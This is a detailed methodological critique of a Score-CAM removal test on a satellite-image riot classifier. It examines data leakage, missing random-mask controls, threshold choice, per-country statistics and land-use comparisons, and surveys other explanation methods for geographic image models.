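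or about 3 points. The 95 per cent interval runs from roughly 6 to 18 points. With 50 tiles and the same proportions, it would run from about 0 to 24.

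## A full case: masking satellite images in a riot classifier

Warnke and Runfola blanked out an average of 1.6 per cent of each tile in their removal test, and the riot classifier's accuracy fell from 89.41 to 68.54 per cent. They conclude that Score-CAM can find places that matter to the network, though not consistently. The fall is large for such a small area, but nearly all of it comes from the riot tiles. Without a random-region control, it is hard to tell how much of the fall depends on which regions the heat maps highlighted.

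### The tiles

The riot locations come from the Armed Conflict Location and Event Data Project (ACLED), a database that draws mainly on news reports. Warnke and Runfola labelled both riots and protests as riots, and kept only events that ACLED places in a specific neighbourhood. For each event, they obtained a scene taken 24 to 48 hours beforehand by PlanetScope, a group of small imaging satellites, with no more than 50 per cent cloud. They cut a one-square-kilometre tile from the riot neighbourhood. The matching non-riot tile came from a random place elsewhere in the same scene that had more than 300 inhabitants per square kilometre.

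Taking both tiles from one scene is a good design choice because they share a date, a sensor and a season, so the network cannot use these to tell them apart. It can still use the difference between a city centre and its outskirts. The sampling procedure puts non-riot tiles at least 10 kilometres from the riot neighbourhood, and the neighbourhoods with the most events include Central Athens, the centre of Rome and Jongno in Seoul, so a network that had only learned to recognise city centres might do quite well.

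The dataset has 32,548 tiles from 24 countries, half of them riot tiles. South Korea supplies 7,494 tiles and Iraq, the smallest contributor, supplies 506. Warnke and Runfola held back about 20 per cent of each country's tiles for testing, which gave 3,245 riot and 3,245 non-riot tiles. They describe no step to keep tiles of the same neighbourhood from being divided between the training and test sets, and some neighbourhoods recur many times. Saddar in Karachi appears 278 times in the event data and District 6 of Tehran 270 times, each time as the same square kilometre on a different date. Many test tiles therefore probably show places that also appear in the training tiles.

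*Predicting cell phone adoption metrics using satellite imagery* (2020) recommends splitting such data by area, because this is closer to how a model would be used in new regions. Repeated tiles from the same location may affect accuracy a good deal here. A ResNet18 trained on only one riot tile and one non-riot tile per location reached just 65 per cent accuracy, although it also had far fewer training tiles.

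A heat map is harder to interpret when the network can recognise the place in the image. If it recognises Jongno by one large roof, hiding that roof may change the label. The removal test will then correctly show that the network depended on the roof, even though the roof may have nothing to do with riots.

### The network and the size of its masks

The network was a ResNet18 pretrained to classify ImageNet photographs. Its last layers may differ from the standard design, because Warnke and Runfola followed the procedures of an earlier riot classifier, which replaced the single layer of weights after the pooling with layers of 128, 64 and 32 units. If the new network kept these layers, its gradients can vary from tile to tile, unlike those of a standard ResNet18, so gradient saturation could affect Grad-CAM.

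Warnke and Runfola computed a Score-CAM map for every test tile, set the highlighted pixels to 0 and ran the same network again. They repeated this for heat-map thresholds from 0 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, and chose 0.8 for the main analysis. The masked pixels would be black if the tiles were masked before normalisation and the mean colour if they were masked after it, but the paper does not specify the order.

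At a threshold of 0.8, the average mask covered 1.6 per cent of the tile, or 16,000 square metres, which is the area of a square 126 metres wide. Comparing this with the grid behind the heat map requires the tile's size in pixels when it enters the network, which Warnke and Runfola do not give. At 3 to 4 metres per pixel, a tile one kilometre wide is 250 to 333 pixels wide, unless the program resizes it to the usual 224.

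| Width of the input | Grid of the last layer | Share of the tile in one cell | Cells in 1.6 per cent of the tile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 224 pixels | 7 by 7 | 2.0% | 0.8 |
| 250 pixels | 8 by 8 | 1.6% | 1.0 |
| 333 pixels | 11 by 11 | 0.8% | 1.9 |

The average mask thus had the area of one or two cells, but it probably did not come from a single bright cell. Enlargement turns an isolated bright cell into a patch of only 0.09 cells above a threshold of 0.8. For a row of $n$ equally bright cells with dark surroundings, the area above a threshold $t$, in cells, is

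$$2(n-1)(1-t) + 4\,\big[(1-t)+t\ln t\big]$$

With $t = 0.8$, two cells give a mask with 0.49 times the area of one cell, and three give 0.89 times, or 1.0 and 1.8 per cent of the tile on a 7 by 7 grid. A typical mask would then come from two or three neighbouring cells with similar values, and the evidence could lie anywhere within those cells.

The average also does not show how much the masked area varied between tiles. Some may have lost 0.2 per cent and others 10 per cent. Warnke and Runfola do not report the masked area separately for riot and non-riot tiles, so a difference in area could account for part of the difference between the classes.

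Warnke (2025), in *Using Deep Learning and XAI to Understand Global Conflict*, later found that the cues that matter for these predictions typically measure 30 to 40 metres. A square 40 metres wide covers 0.16 per cent of a tile, a tenth of the area of the average mask, so a mask that hides such a cue usually hides much of its surroundings too. *Towards Explaining Satellite Based Poverty Predictions with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) found the same mismatch: its Grad-CAM maps were too coarse to agree with other evidence that the network reacted to small pieces of infrastructure.

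### What masking did to the labels

The counts before and after masking show where the loss of accuracy came from.

| | Original tiles | Masked tiles |
|---|---|---|
| Riot tiles with the label riot (true positives) | 2,903 | 1,607 |
| Riot tiles with the label non-riot (false negatives) | 342 | 1,638 |
| Non-riot tiles with the label non-riot (true negatives) | 2,900 | 2,841 |
| Non-riot tiles with the label riot (false positives) | 345 | 404 |
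| Accuracy | 89.41% | 68.54% |
| Riot recall | 89.46% | 49.52% |
| Non-riot recall | 89.37% | 87.55% |
| Precision for riot | 89.38% | 79.91% |

After masking, the network classified 1,355 fewer tiles correctly, and riot tiles accounted for 1,296 of that drop, or 96 per cent. Riot recall fell by 40 percentage points and non-riot recall by less than 2. The network labelled 3,248 tiles as riot before masking, almost exactly half of the total, and 2,011 afterwards.

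These are net changes. If some of the 342 riot tiles that the network had misclassified became correct, more than 1,296 of the 2,903 true positives must have changed to non-riot. The number that changed is between 1,296 and 1,638, or 45 to 56 per cent of the true positives.

Warnke and Runfola also measured the change in confidence. They took the softmax value of the class predicted for the original tile and subtracted that class's value after masking. In their example, a non-riot value that falls from 0.99 to 0.71 gives a shift of 0.28. The mean shift over all 6,490 tiles was 0.25, but few tiles had a shift near that value. About 3,000 tiles showed no change, and many others clustered near 0.95. About 1,700 tiles with a shift of 0.95 would alone produce this mean, which is consistent with the finding that at least 1,355 tiles changed label.

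The two clusters arose because masking affected the true positives differently. The classifier lost nearly all its confidence on about half of them and kept it on the rest, while its confidence on the true negatives hardly changed. Warnke and Runfola take this as a sign that Score-CAM found the key features in some riot tiles and missed them in others.

Softmax may have exaggerated the split, because the same change in the logits can flip one prediction but barely change the probability of a more confident one. Warnke and Runfola advise reading only the direction of a shift, not its size. A histogram of the change in logits would show whether there really were two kinds of riot tile.

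### Why the non-riot tiles barely changed

Warnke and Runfola think the difference between the classes arises because the network treats every tile as non-riot unless it detects riot features. Hiding those features would return a riot tile to the non-riot default, but a non-riot tile has no riot features to hide. This is plausible because the non-riot tiles are random pieces of city and may have nothing in common.

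How far the results support this account depends on the class that the heat maps explain. Score-CAM needs the user to choose a class, which is one of the inputs in the pseudocode that Wang and colleagues give. Warnke and Runfola write that the maps show the regions important for each image's "classification". This most naturally means the class that the network predicted, but they never name the class. There are three possibilities:

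| Class used for the heat map | What the mask should hide on true negatives | What the mask should hide on false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Riot on every tile | Evidence for riot | Evidence for riot |
| The predicted class | Evidence for non-riot | Evidence for riot |
| The correct class | Evidence for non-riot | Evidence for non-riot |

If every map was for the riot class, the stability of the true negatives is trivial, because removing riot evidence from a tile already classified as non-riot should not change the output. If the maps were for the predicted or the correct class, the result is more interesting, because the network still classified these tiles as non-riot without its best evidence for that class. This would be expected if non-riot were the default. The class would matter less if the program had passed probabilities through a softmax over channels, since the riot and non-riot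 maps would then be nearly the same.

The masks themselves might also push any tile towards non-riot, whatever they cover, because they fill the removed region with zeros. Some tiles, including certain non-riot tiles from Athens, already have blank areas where the satellite scene did not cover the full square kilometre. If blank areas were more common among non-riot tiles, the network could have learned to associate them with that class. Masking would then lower riot recall without affecting the true negatives, which are already classified as non-riot. The difference in how masking affected the two classes therefore does not help to choose between this explanation and Warnke and Runfola's.

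The false positives are more informative. They rose from 345 to 404, so the predictions for at least 59 non-riot tiles must have changed from non-riot to riot. The rise is probably not due to chance. Treating the tiles as independent, it is 2.2 standard errors from zero even if all 345 original false positives became correct and 404 other tiles replaced them. If the hole only pushed tiles towards non-riot, the number of false positives would have fallen, so that effect cannot be the whole explanation. It could still be most of it, because 59 tiles are few beside the 1,296 that the riot class lost.

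The rise in false positives does not fit Warnke and Runfola's account very well either. On that account, a false positive is a non-riot tile in which the network detected apparent riot features. Hiding those features should return the tile to non-riot, so false positives should have fallen roughly as true positives did. If about half of the 345 did return, some 230 true negatives, or 8 per cent of them, must have changed to riot to bring the total to 404. Either the network does use some features as evidence for non-riot, or some of the holes left by the mask resembled riot features. Earlier heat maps from the same line of work point to the first explanation, since they highlighted sports stadiums in tiles that the network had classified as non-riot.

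The rise in false positives also makes it less likely that every map was a riot map. If they all were, masking should have reduced false positives, and only the effect of the holes themselves could have offset that reduction. Maps for the correct class would be expected to produce a rise, but the test would then have used the right answers to decide what to hide. Warnke and Runfola could resolve much of this by reporting how many tiles in each of the four groups changed label.

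### The missing control

Warnke and Runfola report no random-region control. They compare each masked tile with its original and call this a controlled comparison because nothing else changed. But masking both removed what was in the highlighted region and gave the network a block of zeros.

Moving each tile's mask to a random position would change only what the block covers. If riot recall were then 85 per cent, about 35 of the 40 points would depend on the position Score-CAM selected. If it were 55 per cent, only about 5 points would. With 3,245 riot tiles, the standard error of the difference in recall between the two placements would be little more than 1 point, so even one random placement per tile would be enough to distinguish these outcomes.

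The control would have taken little compute. Running 20 thresholds on 6,490 tiles takes about 130,000 forward passes, and running 20 random placements per tile at the chosen threshold would take the same number, with no new heat maps.

The best argument for Warnke and Runfola's interpretation is that a hole of 1.6 per cent seems too small to lower recall by 40 points by its presence alone. Klotz and colleagues' farmland score barely changed after a much larger removal. But farmland repeats across the tile, and a sharp-edged block of zeros may be more disruptive in a dense city than in a field. The riot network might also be unusually sensitive to holes. Until someone runs the control, the most likely explanation is that the mask's position accounts for much of the loss, though exactly how much is unknown.

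### Does Score-CAM succeed on half of the riot tiles?

Warnke and Runfola describe Score-CAM as having localised the relevant features in about half of the true positives and missed them in the other half. The figure of one half comes largely from how they chose the threshold. They plotted the true positive rate and the false negative rate at each threshold and picked 0.8 because the two lines crossed there. Every riot tile is either a true positive or a false negative, so

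$$\text{TPR} + \text{FNR} = 1$$

and the lines can only cross at 50 per cent. Choosing the crossing means choosing the threshold at which the network gets half of the riot tiles wrong. Since it got about 90 per cent of them right beforehand, roughly half of the true positives had to change label. Warnke and Runfola present the equal rates as a finding about the heat maps, but any heat map whose masks eventually pushed riot recall below 50 per cent would have a threshold with this property. (They also write that false positives outnumber true positives at 0.8. Their counts show that false negatives do, by 1,638 to 1,607.)

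The success rate depended on the threshold. Higher thresholds remove less of the tile, so riot recall rose steadily with the threshold. At 0.6, more riot tiles would have changed label, so Score-CAM would have seemed to succeed more often, while at 0.9 it would have seemed to fail on most of them.

Warnke and Runfola infer that the few pixels selected by thresholds above 0.8 are not critical to the prediction, because masking them has little effect. Those pixels are the brightest on the map, and the mask at 0.8 also covers them, so the masks differ mainly in area. Raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 halves the patch produced by a row of three bright cells and shrinks the patch produced by a single cell by three quarters. Part of a small cue may then remain visible around the edges of the masked patch.

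The informative measure is the loss of recall for a given area removed. Here, removing an average of 1.6 per cent of the tile lowered riot recall by 40 points. Another heat map could be compared with Score-CAM on this measure if the test removed the same area from each tile. *Region-CAM* (2025) compares methods on VGG16 by hiding the parts of the image where each map exceeds 85 per cent of its maximum. Its own method lowered accuracy more than Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and LayerCAM did. A fixed threshold favours maps with larger bright regions, so interpreting that ranking requires knowing how much area each method masked. Warnke and Runfola tested only Score-CAM, so their result does not show whether the much faster Grad-CAM would have found the same places.

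A change of label also doesn't establish whether a map was right. Some tiles may have changed label because of the hole itself, and others may have kept their label despite having correct maps, because enough evidence remained elsewhere in the tile. The poverty network's output seemed to depend mostly on how many small features an image contained. A riot network that worked this way could lose the most important cluster of features and still give the same answer. Warnke and Runfola allow for this when they suggest that the relevant features may have extended beyond the masked area or depended on their context.

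Measuring a true success rate would require knowing which pixels the network used in each tile. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* uses artificial images whose correct attributions are known in advance, but no comparable images exist for riots.

### Differences between countries

The loss of accuracy varied widely by country, from 11.4 points in Russia to 30.4 in both the United Kingdom and Taiwan. Warnke and Runfola see this variation as the clearest evidence of Score-CAM's limits, since a method that consistently found riot features should have produced similar losses everywhere.

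Many of the countries have few test tiles. Suppose that $b$ of a country's $n$ tiles changed from right to wrong and $c$ from wrong to right. The standard error of the loss is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

The published accuracies give only the difference $b-c$, which is 34 tiles for the United Kingdom and 15 for Russia. The standard error is smallest if no tile changed from wrong to right, and largest if every initially wrong tile became right.

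| Country | Test tiles | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Loss in points | Standard error in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 112 | 83.9% | 53.6% | 30.4 | 4.3 to 6.9 |
| Taiwan | 112 | 82.1% | 51.8% | 30.4 | 4.3 to 7.1 |
| South Korea | 1,498 | 92.1% | 69.0% | 23.1 | 1.1 to 1.5 |
| Iran | 466 | 94.4% | 82.2% | 12.2 | 1.5 to 2.2 |
| Russia | 132 | 78.0% | 66.7% | 11.4 | 2.8 to 6.4 |

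The 19-point gap between the United Kingdom and Russia has a standard error of 5 to 9 points. It is also the largest gap among 24 countries, and picking the two extremes tends to exaggerate a difference. The gap between South Korea and Iran is a better example. It is only 11 points, but that is at least four standard errors because both countries have many tiles.

All these standard errors assume that the tiles are independent, which is doubtful because some neighbourhoods appear repeatedly. Two districts of Tehran may account for up to 538 of Iran's 1,167 riot tiles, and Central Athens for up to 247 of Greece's 317. A country's result may therefore depend on how masking affected one or two places.

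Repeated images of the same places might explain some of the small losses. A network trained on images of central Athens from 200 different dates might recognise it from any part of the tile, so hiding one part would have little effect. Greece's loss of only 12.7 points is consistent with this. But Italy lost 20.1 points, close to the overall figure, even though central Rome may supply up to 222 of its 364 riot tiles. Testing the idea would require results for individual neighbourhoods.

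Warnke and Runfola also found no link between the network's original accuracy in a country and how much accuracy it lost after masking. The published figures give a correlation of about −0.01 across the 24 countries. Warnke and Runfola suggest that riot features may differ between cultures or regions, and that Score-CAM may suit some kinds of feature better than others.

Even a real difference between countries might not come from Score-CAM. The average mask may have been larger in the United Kingdom than in Iran, or the network may have relied on one compact area in British tiles and on evidence spread across the whole tile in Iranian ones. In either case, the heat maps could be equally faithful in both countries. The number of test tiles also explains part of the difference. The network had labelled 50 riot tiles correctly in both the United Kingdom and Russia. If masking had made it mislabel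 all of them, accuracy would have fallen by 45 percentage points in the United Kingdom but only 38 in Russia, which has more test tiles.

### Moscow, London and one road junction

Warnke and Runfola illustrate the inconsistency with two riot tiles, one from central Moscow and one from London, that the network classified correctly. After masking, the network still classified the Moscow tile as riot but classified the London tile as non-riot. They conclude that Score-CAM found the decisive features in London but not in Moscow. They add that the highlighted regions look similar and have similar land use, and they do not use the pair to explain the gap between the two countries.

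The two heat maps could be equally good even though masking changed only the London tile's label. If the riot logit led by 6 points in Moscow and by 2 in London, and each mask reduced that lead by 4 points, only the London tile would change label. Comparing the logits before and after masking would show whether the tiles differed in this way. The London result also needs the random-mask control. If random masks of the same size also changed that tile's label to non-riot, the result would not single out the highlighted region as the reason for the riot label.

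Another riot tile contains several road junctions that look alike. Only one has heat map values above the threshold of 0.8, and masking it changed the predicted label to non-riot. Warnke and Runfola suggest that some instances of a feature may influence the network more than others, perhaps because of their surroundings.

A simpler explanation is the cutoff. If one junction reaches 1 on the heat map and another reaches 0.78, the mask hides the first and leaves the second untouched, although their values are close. Printing the unthresholded values at each junction would show whether this happened. If the values do differ greatly, the reason must be in the activation maps, because Score-CAM gives each map a single weight for the whole tile. Some filters must have responded more strongly to the highlighted junction or to something else in the same cell, which is large enough to contain the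 junction and the surrounding buildings.

The other junctions would also make a good control for this tile. The tester could move the mask to each of them and run the network again. If the label changed only when the mask covered the highlighted junction, the network would depend on that one place. If masking any junction changed the label, either the heat map would have highlighted only one of several equally important places, or the network would be reacting to the mask itself.

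## Finding out what the highlighted regions contain

Even if masking a road junction changed the predicted label because of what the mask covered, the heat map would not show whether the network responded to the junction or to the shops around it. To say what a highlighted region means, researchers have to compare it with a labelled reference, such as a land-use map or a set of example images.

### Land use in the riot study

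Warnke and Runfola overlaid their heat maps on the land-use map that Angel, Lamson-Hall and colleagues describe in *Intra-urban land use maps for a global sample of cities*. The version they used covers about 4,000 cities in 5-metre pixels and has seven classes: open space, non-residential areas, roads and four types of residential area, from unplanned settlements to housing projects.

For each tile, they computed the share of each class in the whole tile, $O_i$, and in the region where the heat map exceeded 0.8, $R_i$. They compared the two sets of shares by three measures:

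$$L_1=\sum_i |O_i-R_i|, \qquad L_2=\sqrt{\sum_i (O_i-R_i)^2}, \qquad \cos=\frac{\sum_i O_iR_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i O_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i R_i^2}}$$

The land-use map did not cover 949 of the 6,490 test tiles, which left 5,541. Warnke and Runfola concluded that the highlighted regions had much the same land use as the tiles around them, and that the network had therefore learned patterns that land-use classes do not capture.

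This conclusion relies on a wrong scale. Warnke and Runfola give 7 as the L1 distance between two mixes with no class in common. That would be right if each of the seven shares could differ by a full 1, but both sets of shares add up to 1, so

$$\sum_i |O_i-R_i| \;\le\; \sum_i O_i + \sum_i R_i = 2$$

For the same reason, L2 cannot exceed $\sqrt{2}$, whereas they give $\sqrt{7}$.

| Measure | Mean | Median | Identical mixes | Most different mixes, as printed | Most different mixes, correct | Test value |
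|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0 | 7 | 2 | 3.5 |
| L2 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0 | 2.65 | 1.41 | 1.3 |
| Cosine | 0.79 | 0.88 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

The significance tests compared each mean with a value near the middle of the supposed scale. No L1 distance can reach 3.5, so highlighted regions that shared no land use with their tiles would still have counted as similar. The printed p-values of 1 also don't fit the stated hypotheses. For L1, the null hypothesis is a mean of at least 3.5 and the t statistic is −503, which gives a p-value of practically 0.

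The mean L1 distance of 0.70 is also below 1, the correct halfway point, but that cutoff is arbitrary. Half the L1 distance is the share of the region's area that would have to change class for the two mixes to match. At a distance of 0.70, that share is 35 per cent, which is a lot for two mixes described as similar.

The cosine looks more favourable partly because the largest class dominates it. For example, a tile might have 60 per cent planned housing, 25 per cent non-residential land and 15 per cent roads, while its highlighted region contains only planned housing. The cosine is then 0.90, although the region is missing two of the three classes and the L1 distance is 0.80.

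### What a random region would give

Whether 0.70 is large depends on how much a randomly placed region of the same size would differ from its tile. The average highlighted region covers 1.6 hectares, or 640 of the tile's 40,000 pixels on the land-use map. Land use comes in blocks, so a region this small often contains only one or two classes and differs from the tile wherever it is placed.

The same example tile shows how wide the range of possible values is. If the blocks were so large that every region fell inside a single class, the average L1 distance over random positions would be

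$$2\Big(1-\sum_i O_i^2\Big) = 2\,(1-0.445) = 1.11$$

If the classes were instead scattered pixel by pixel, the average would be only about 0.04. Real cities fall between these two cases. The highlighted regions would have unusual land use for their tiles if random regions averaged 0.5, but would be more typical of their tiles than random regions if those averaged 0.9.

The L1 distance also does not show which classes differ. Suppose roads cover 20 per cent of every tile and 55 per cent of every highlighted region. The distance is then 0.70, the same as the published mean, and land use describes the regions very well because they all contain far more road than their tiles. The mean could also be 0.70 if each region differed from its tile in a different way, with no land-use pattern common to the regions. Averaging $R_i-O_i$ over all tiles, separately for each class, would distinguish the two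 cases. For randomly placed regions of any size, this average is zero apart from small effects at the tile's edges.

Errors in the land-use map also make the comparison less reliable. The map's accuracy is 71 per cent for the six classes other than roads, and 85 per cent for roads. Errors spread evenly over the map make a region and its tile look more alike. If 29 per cent of the pixels had classes unrelated to the ground, a true L1 distance of 0.99 would appear as 0.70. Errors clustered in patches could make the region and tile look less alike. The map's coarser levels are more accurate. Angel and colleagues report 86 per cent accuracy for separating open space from built-up land, and 79 per cent when the built-up land is split into residential and non-residential. The comparison could easily be repeated with these classes as a check.

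### Land use over the whole tile

Warnke and Runfola also ran a test without heat maps, fitting a linear regression that predicts the riot label from the land-use shares of the whole tile. It explained 10 per cent of the variance. The network's predicted labels, which are 89 per cent accurate, explain about 62 per cent of the variance.

Ten per cent is weak but not negligible: with equal numbers of riot and non-riot tiles and normally distributed shares, it corresponds to an accuracy of about 63 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A linear model of shares also ignores how land uses are arranged, so a market inside a dense district and a market at its edge can produce the same seven shares.

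Land-use shares, used in this way, are a poor substitute for the network, so that part of the conclusion holds. It is still unclear whether the highlighted regions have distinctive land use, because the published distances neither support nor refute it. A weak link to land use would not show that the network had found unknown signs of unrest, because a network that only recognised individual neighbourhoods could produce the same result.

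### Activation relative to area

Levy Abitbol and Karsai (2020), in *Socioeconomic correlations of urban patterns inferred from aerial images*, used a measure that does show which classes stand out. They trained CNNs to sort aerial images from five French cities into five income classes, with each image covering 200 by 200 metres. They then laid heat maps over a land-use map with 19 classes and computed an activation ratio for each class $u$ in a tile:

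$$r_u=\frac{A_u}{F_u\sum_k A_k}$$

$A_u$ is the total heat-map value inside class $u$, and $F_u$ is the share of the tile that the class covers. A ratio of 1 means that the class's share of the activation equals its share of the area. Roads that cover 20 per cent of a tile and receive 55 per cent of the activation have a ratio of 2.75.

Residential areas had ratios above 1, both in tiles the networks predicted to be poor and in tiles they predicted to be rich. Roads, railways and motorways tended to have ratios above 1 in the tiles predicted to be poor. In the income data, by contrast, natural areas went with higher incomes and commercial or industrial areas with lower ones. The association that Höhl and colleagues cite from this work is closer to the pattern in the income data than to the one in the heat maps. A network can evidently predict income without using everything correlated with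 it, so an overlay of heat maps is poor evidence about what makes a district rich or poor.

The choice of heat map weakens the residential finding. Levy Abitbol and Karsai used Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by one from Guided Backpropagation, the method that failed the parameter randomisation test. If Guided Grad-CAM maps mostly trace edges, housing will be bright because it has more edges than fields or water. Computing the same ratios with an untrained network would show how much of the effect comes from training.

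Levy Abitbol and Karsai also found that the ratio for dense housing was usually higher in tiles that also contained water or natural areas. They concluded that land-use classes activate differently depending on their neighbours, but the formula produces such an increase by itself. In a tile covered entirely by housing, the ratio is 1, because housing has all the area and all the activation. If water replaces half the housing and receives no activation, the ratio becomes 2, even if the remaining housing activates the network as before.

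Recent work on a different kind of model shows why matches with land-cover maps should be compared with a random baseline. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Benson, Yang and Reichstein, 2026) studies embeddings, the lists of numbers that a large model computes to summarise each 10-metre pixel of the Earth's surface. The researchers trained a second network to rebuild each embedding from a few active features out of 1,024, then compared every feature with 20 groups of mapped concepts, such as water and cropland. For one set of embeddings, 88 per cent of the features matched at most one group, and most matched none. A typical (median) number in the original embeddings matched 12 groups.

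A version that built the embeddings from fixed random patterns had similarly selective features, so selectivity alone is not evidence of successful training. Benson and colleagues conclude that the selectivity comes from allowing only a few features to be active at a time. Training did improve how accurately the network rebuilt the embeddings.

### Splitting a region into objects

A land-use class covers whole blocks, but people usually explain a picture by naming objects. In *Object-Level Explanations for Image Geolocation Models*, Durrieu, Muller and colleagues (2026) tried to identify objects from heat maps of street-level photographs. They trained a ResNet50 on 100,000 photographs to tell France, India and Japan apart, and it reached 87.42 per cent accuracy on test images.

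Heat maps were computed for a separate set of 600 photographs, and the brightest pixels in each map were kept. A segmentation model divided each photograph into coherent pieces, which served as candidate objects. Each piece got a score that combined its overlap with the bright pixels, its average heat-map value and the heat-map value at its centre. The high-scoring pieces were enclosed in slightly padded rectangles.

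Durrieu and colleagues then tested these rectangles in two ways, by removing them and by keeping only them. As a control, they used random rectangles of similar size and coverage, averaging over ten draws per photograph. With all four heat-map methods they tried, including Score-CAM, removing the selected rectangles reduced accuracy more than removing random ones, and keeping only the selected rectangles preserved more accuracy than keeping only random ones.

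These results are better evidence than a removal test without a control, but they don't isolate the heat map's contribution. A random rectangle may contain only sky, while a segmentation model tends to pick out distinct things such as cars and walls. Choosing segmented pieces at random from the same photograph would be a stricter control. Comparisons between segmentation models are also complicated by coverage, since the model that found the most pieces did better than the others in both tests, and Durrieu and colleagues suggest this was because of its wider coverage.

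The procedure does not label the pieces, so Durrieu and colleagues looked through them and recognised vehicles, walls, street signs and road markings, along with fragments of larger structures and some shapeless areas.

Satellite tiles would be harder, since a single Score-CAM cell can cover dozens of objects. Using the heat-map value at the centre of each piece is also less reliable for ring-shaped or curved pieces, since the centre of a bending road may lie outside the road.

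In *What's in an Earth Embedding?*, Betti, Ricke and colleagues (2026) used heat maps to explain SatCLIP, a model trained to match coordinates with satellite images. They found its heat maps on satellite images harder to read than those of a similar model on ordinary photographs. They cut the highlighted regions out of 50 images from each of four cities and used an ImageNet network to group crops that looked alike. The groups included road patterns, the edges of rivers and ports, and large structures such as stadiums.

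Grouping makes it easier to see what recurs across many tiles, but a person still has to inspect and name the groups. Betti and colleagues found roundabouts in the European cities, and suburban housing clusters and large industrial buildings in the American ones. The cities themselves differ in these ways, so random crops from them might well show the same contrast. For riot tiles, it would be useful to compare how often each group occurs among highlighted crops and among random crops of equal size.

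### Starting from named concepts

Researchers can also start with named concepts and look for them inside the network. Obadic, Levering and colleagues (2024) did this in *Contrastive Pretraining for Visual Concept Explanations of Socioeconomic Outcomes* because heat maps mark pixels but don't identify what they represent. They used testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), which needs a set of example images for each concept. They took seven concepts from labelled French aerial images: water, natural vegetation, agriculture, impervious surfaces such as paving, and residential areas of low, medium and high density. Buildings had to cover more than 90 per cent of each high-density example image.

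The program runs the examples through the trained network and stores the activations of one layer. A linear classifier then learns to separate the activations for one concept from those for 500 random examples of the other concepts. The vector $v$ perpendicular to the boundary points towards the concept. For an image with activations $a$, the sensitivity of the output $h$ to the concept is

$$S=\nabla h(a)\cdot v$$

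If $S$ is positive, shifting the activations slightly towards the concept raises the output. The TCAV score is the share of images for which $S$ is positive. Obadic and colleagues replaced the plain gradient with Integrated Gradients, which accumulates gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one.

One ResNet-50 network predicted household income in Paris using 18,446 images, and another predicted how liveable an area is in 13 Dutch cities using 51,781. Vegetation was associated with high values of both outcomes, and medium-density housing with lower values. The networks were most sensitive to vegetation in the richest and most liveable areas.

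Obadic and colleagues interpret this to mean that adding vegetation to a rich area raises the income the network predicts. But their calculation shifts activations inside the network rather than adding vegetation to the images. The vegetation vector may also reflect other features that set those examples apart, such as the absence of buildings. Vectors learned from random sets of images would show how much sensitivity arises by chance, but the researchers don't report that comparison.

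TCAV describes how the network responds to a concept, but gives no location. It could show that dense housing raises the riot score, but not that the bright patch on a particular tile is dense housing. At the last layer of a standard ResNet18, the plain gradient is the same for every tile, so each concept has one fixed sensitivity and its TCAV score is either 0 or 100 per cent. Using an earlier layer avoids this.

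The example images also have to suit the network. Obadic and colleagues warn that the meaning of a geographical concept changes with scale and can differ between cultures. Their examples have 20-centimetre pixels, at least 225 of which fit into one pixel of the riot tiles, so a building that is obvious in the examples may be blurred in the riot tiles.

### Removing things by name

A classifier can avoid the need to interpret regions afterwards if it computes its answer from named parts. *APERTURE* (Mondal, Batra and Mall, 2026) classifies satellite images of industrial sites this way. A vision-language model estimates whether each listed part is visible, and the class score is the average of these estimates. The program zooms in to look for small parts, since a chimney may take up less than 0.4 per cent of the image. This approach needs a list of relevant parts, which experts can write for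 a power station but not for a riot.

The removal test used by Mondal and colleagues would still be useful for riots. In 90 images, they erased three named parts one after another by inpainting, such as the chimney, cooling tower and coal stockpile of a coal power station, and measured how far the correct class's score fell. Across the six classes, the score fell by an average of 0.04 after the first part was erased and 0.43 after all three were. For iron and steel works, it fell by only 0.06 after all three, so either those parts contributed little to the score or the remaining parts made up for them. Erasing an equal area of irrelevant ground would show how much of each fall comes from the editing itself.

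A test of this kind for riots could use the heat maps only to choose a candidate feature, such as road junctions. The tester would locate the junctions on new tiles with a street map, hide them, and separately hide equal areas of ordinary road on the same tiles. If riot recall fell clearly further with the junctions hidden than with the ordinary road hidden, that would be direct evidence that the network uses junctions, even if the heat maps were unreliable.

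## Choosing between Score-CAM and other heat maps

Score-CAM beat Grad-CAM in the experiments that introduced it and came first in two later comparisons on overhead images of buildings. Its lead is widest in tests that keep only the highlighted pixels, which closely resemble how it sets its own weights. In several newer comparisons, it does worse than Grad-CAM when the tester removes those pixels instead. For a network that ends like a standard ResNet18, several of the methods that need less computation produce the same map.

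### The original ImageNet comparison

Wang and colleagues compared the methods on 2,000 ImageNet photographs, using VGG16.

| Measure | Better when | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ | Score-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average Drop | lower | 47.8% | 45.5% | 31.5% |
| Average Increase | higher | 19.6% | 18.9% | 30.6% |
| Deletion | lower | 0.089 | 0.082 | 0.077 |
| Insertion | higher | 0.357 | 0.346 | 0.386 |

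Score-CAM scored best on all four measures. Compared with Grad-CAM, it cut Average Drop by a third but improved deletion by only 13 per cent and insertion by 8 per cent. The paper gives no standard errors. In *One Size Doesn't Fit All*, deletion scores averaged over 500 ImageNet images have standard errors of about 0.005, which would halve with 2,000 images. Judging by those figures, the deletion gap of 0.012 is probably real, though small.

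VGG16 was also a favourable choice for Score-CAM, because Grad-CAM's gradients can saturate in its final layers, unlike those of a standard ResNet18.

### Does Average Drop favour Score-CAM?

Average Drop runs the network on the image masked by the finished heat map. Score-CAM does the same with each activation map to find its weights. Wang and colleagues describe Average Drop and Average Increase as similar to the concept behind their Score-CAM weights.

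This resemblance is not a problem by itself. If the goal is to find which part of a tile is enough for the riot label, it makes sense to use a method that looks for such parts and to check it with a keep-only test. Score-CAM also doesn't optimise Average Drop directly, because it never runs the network on the finished heat map, and adding good masks together doesn't always produce a good mask.

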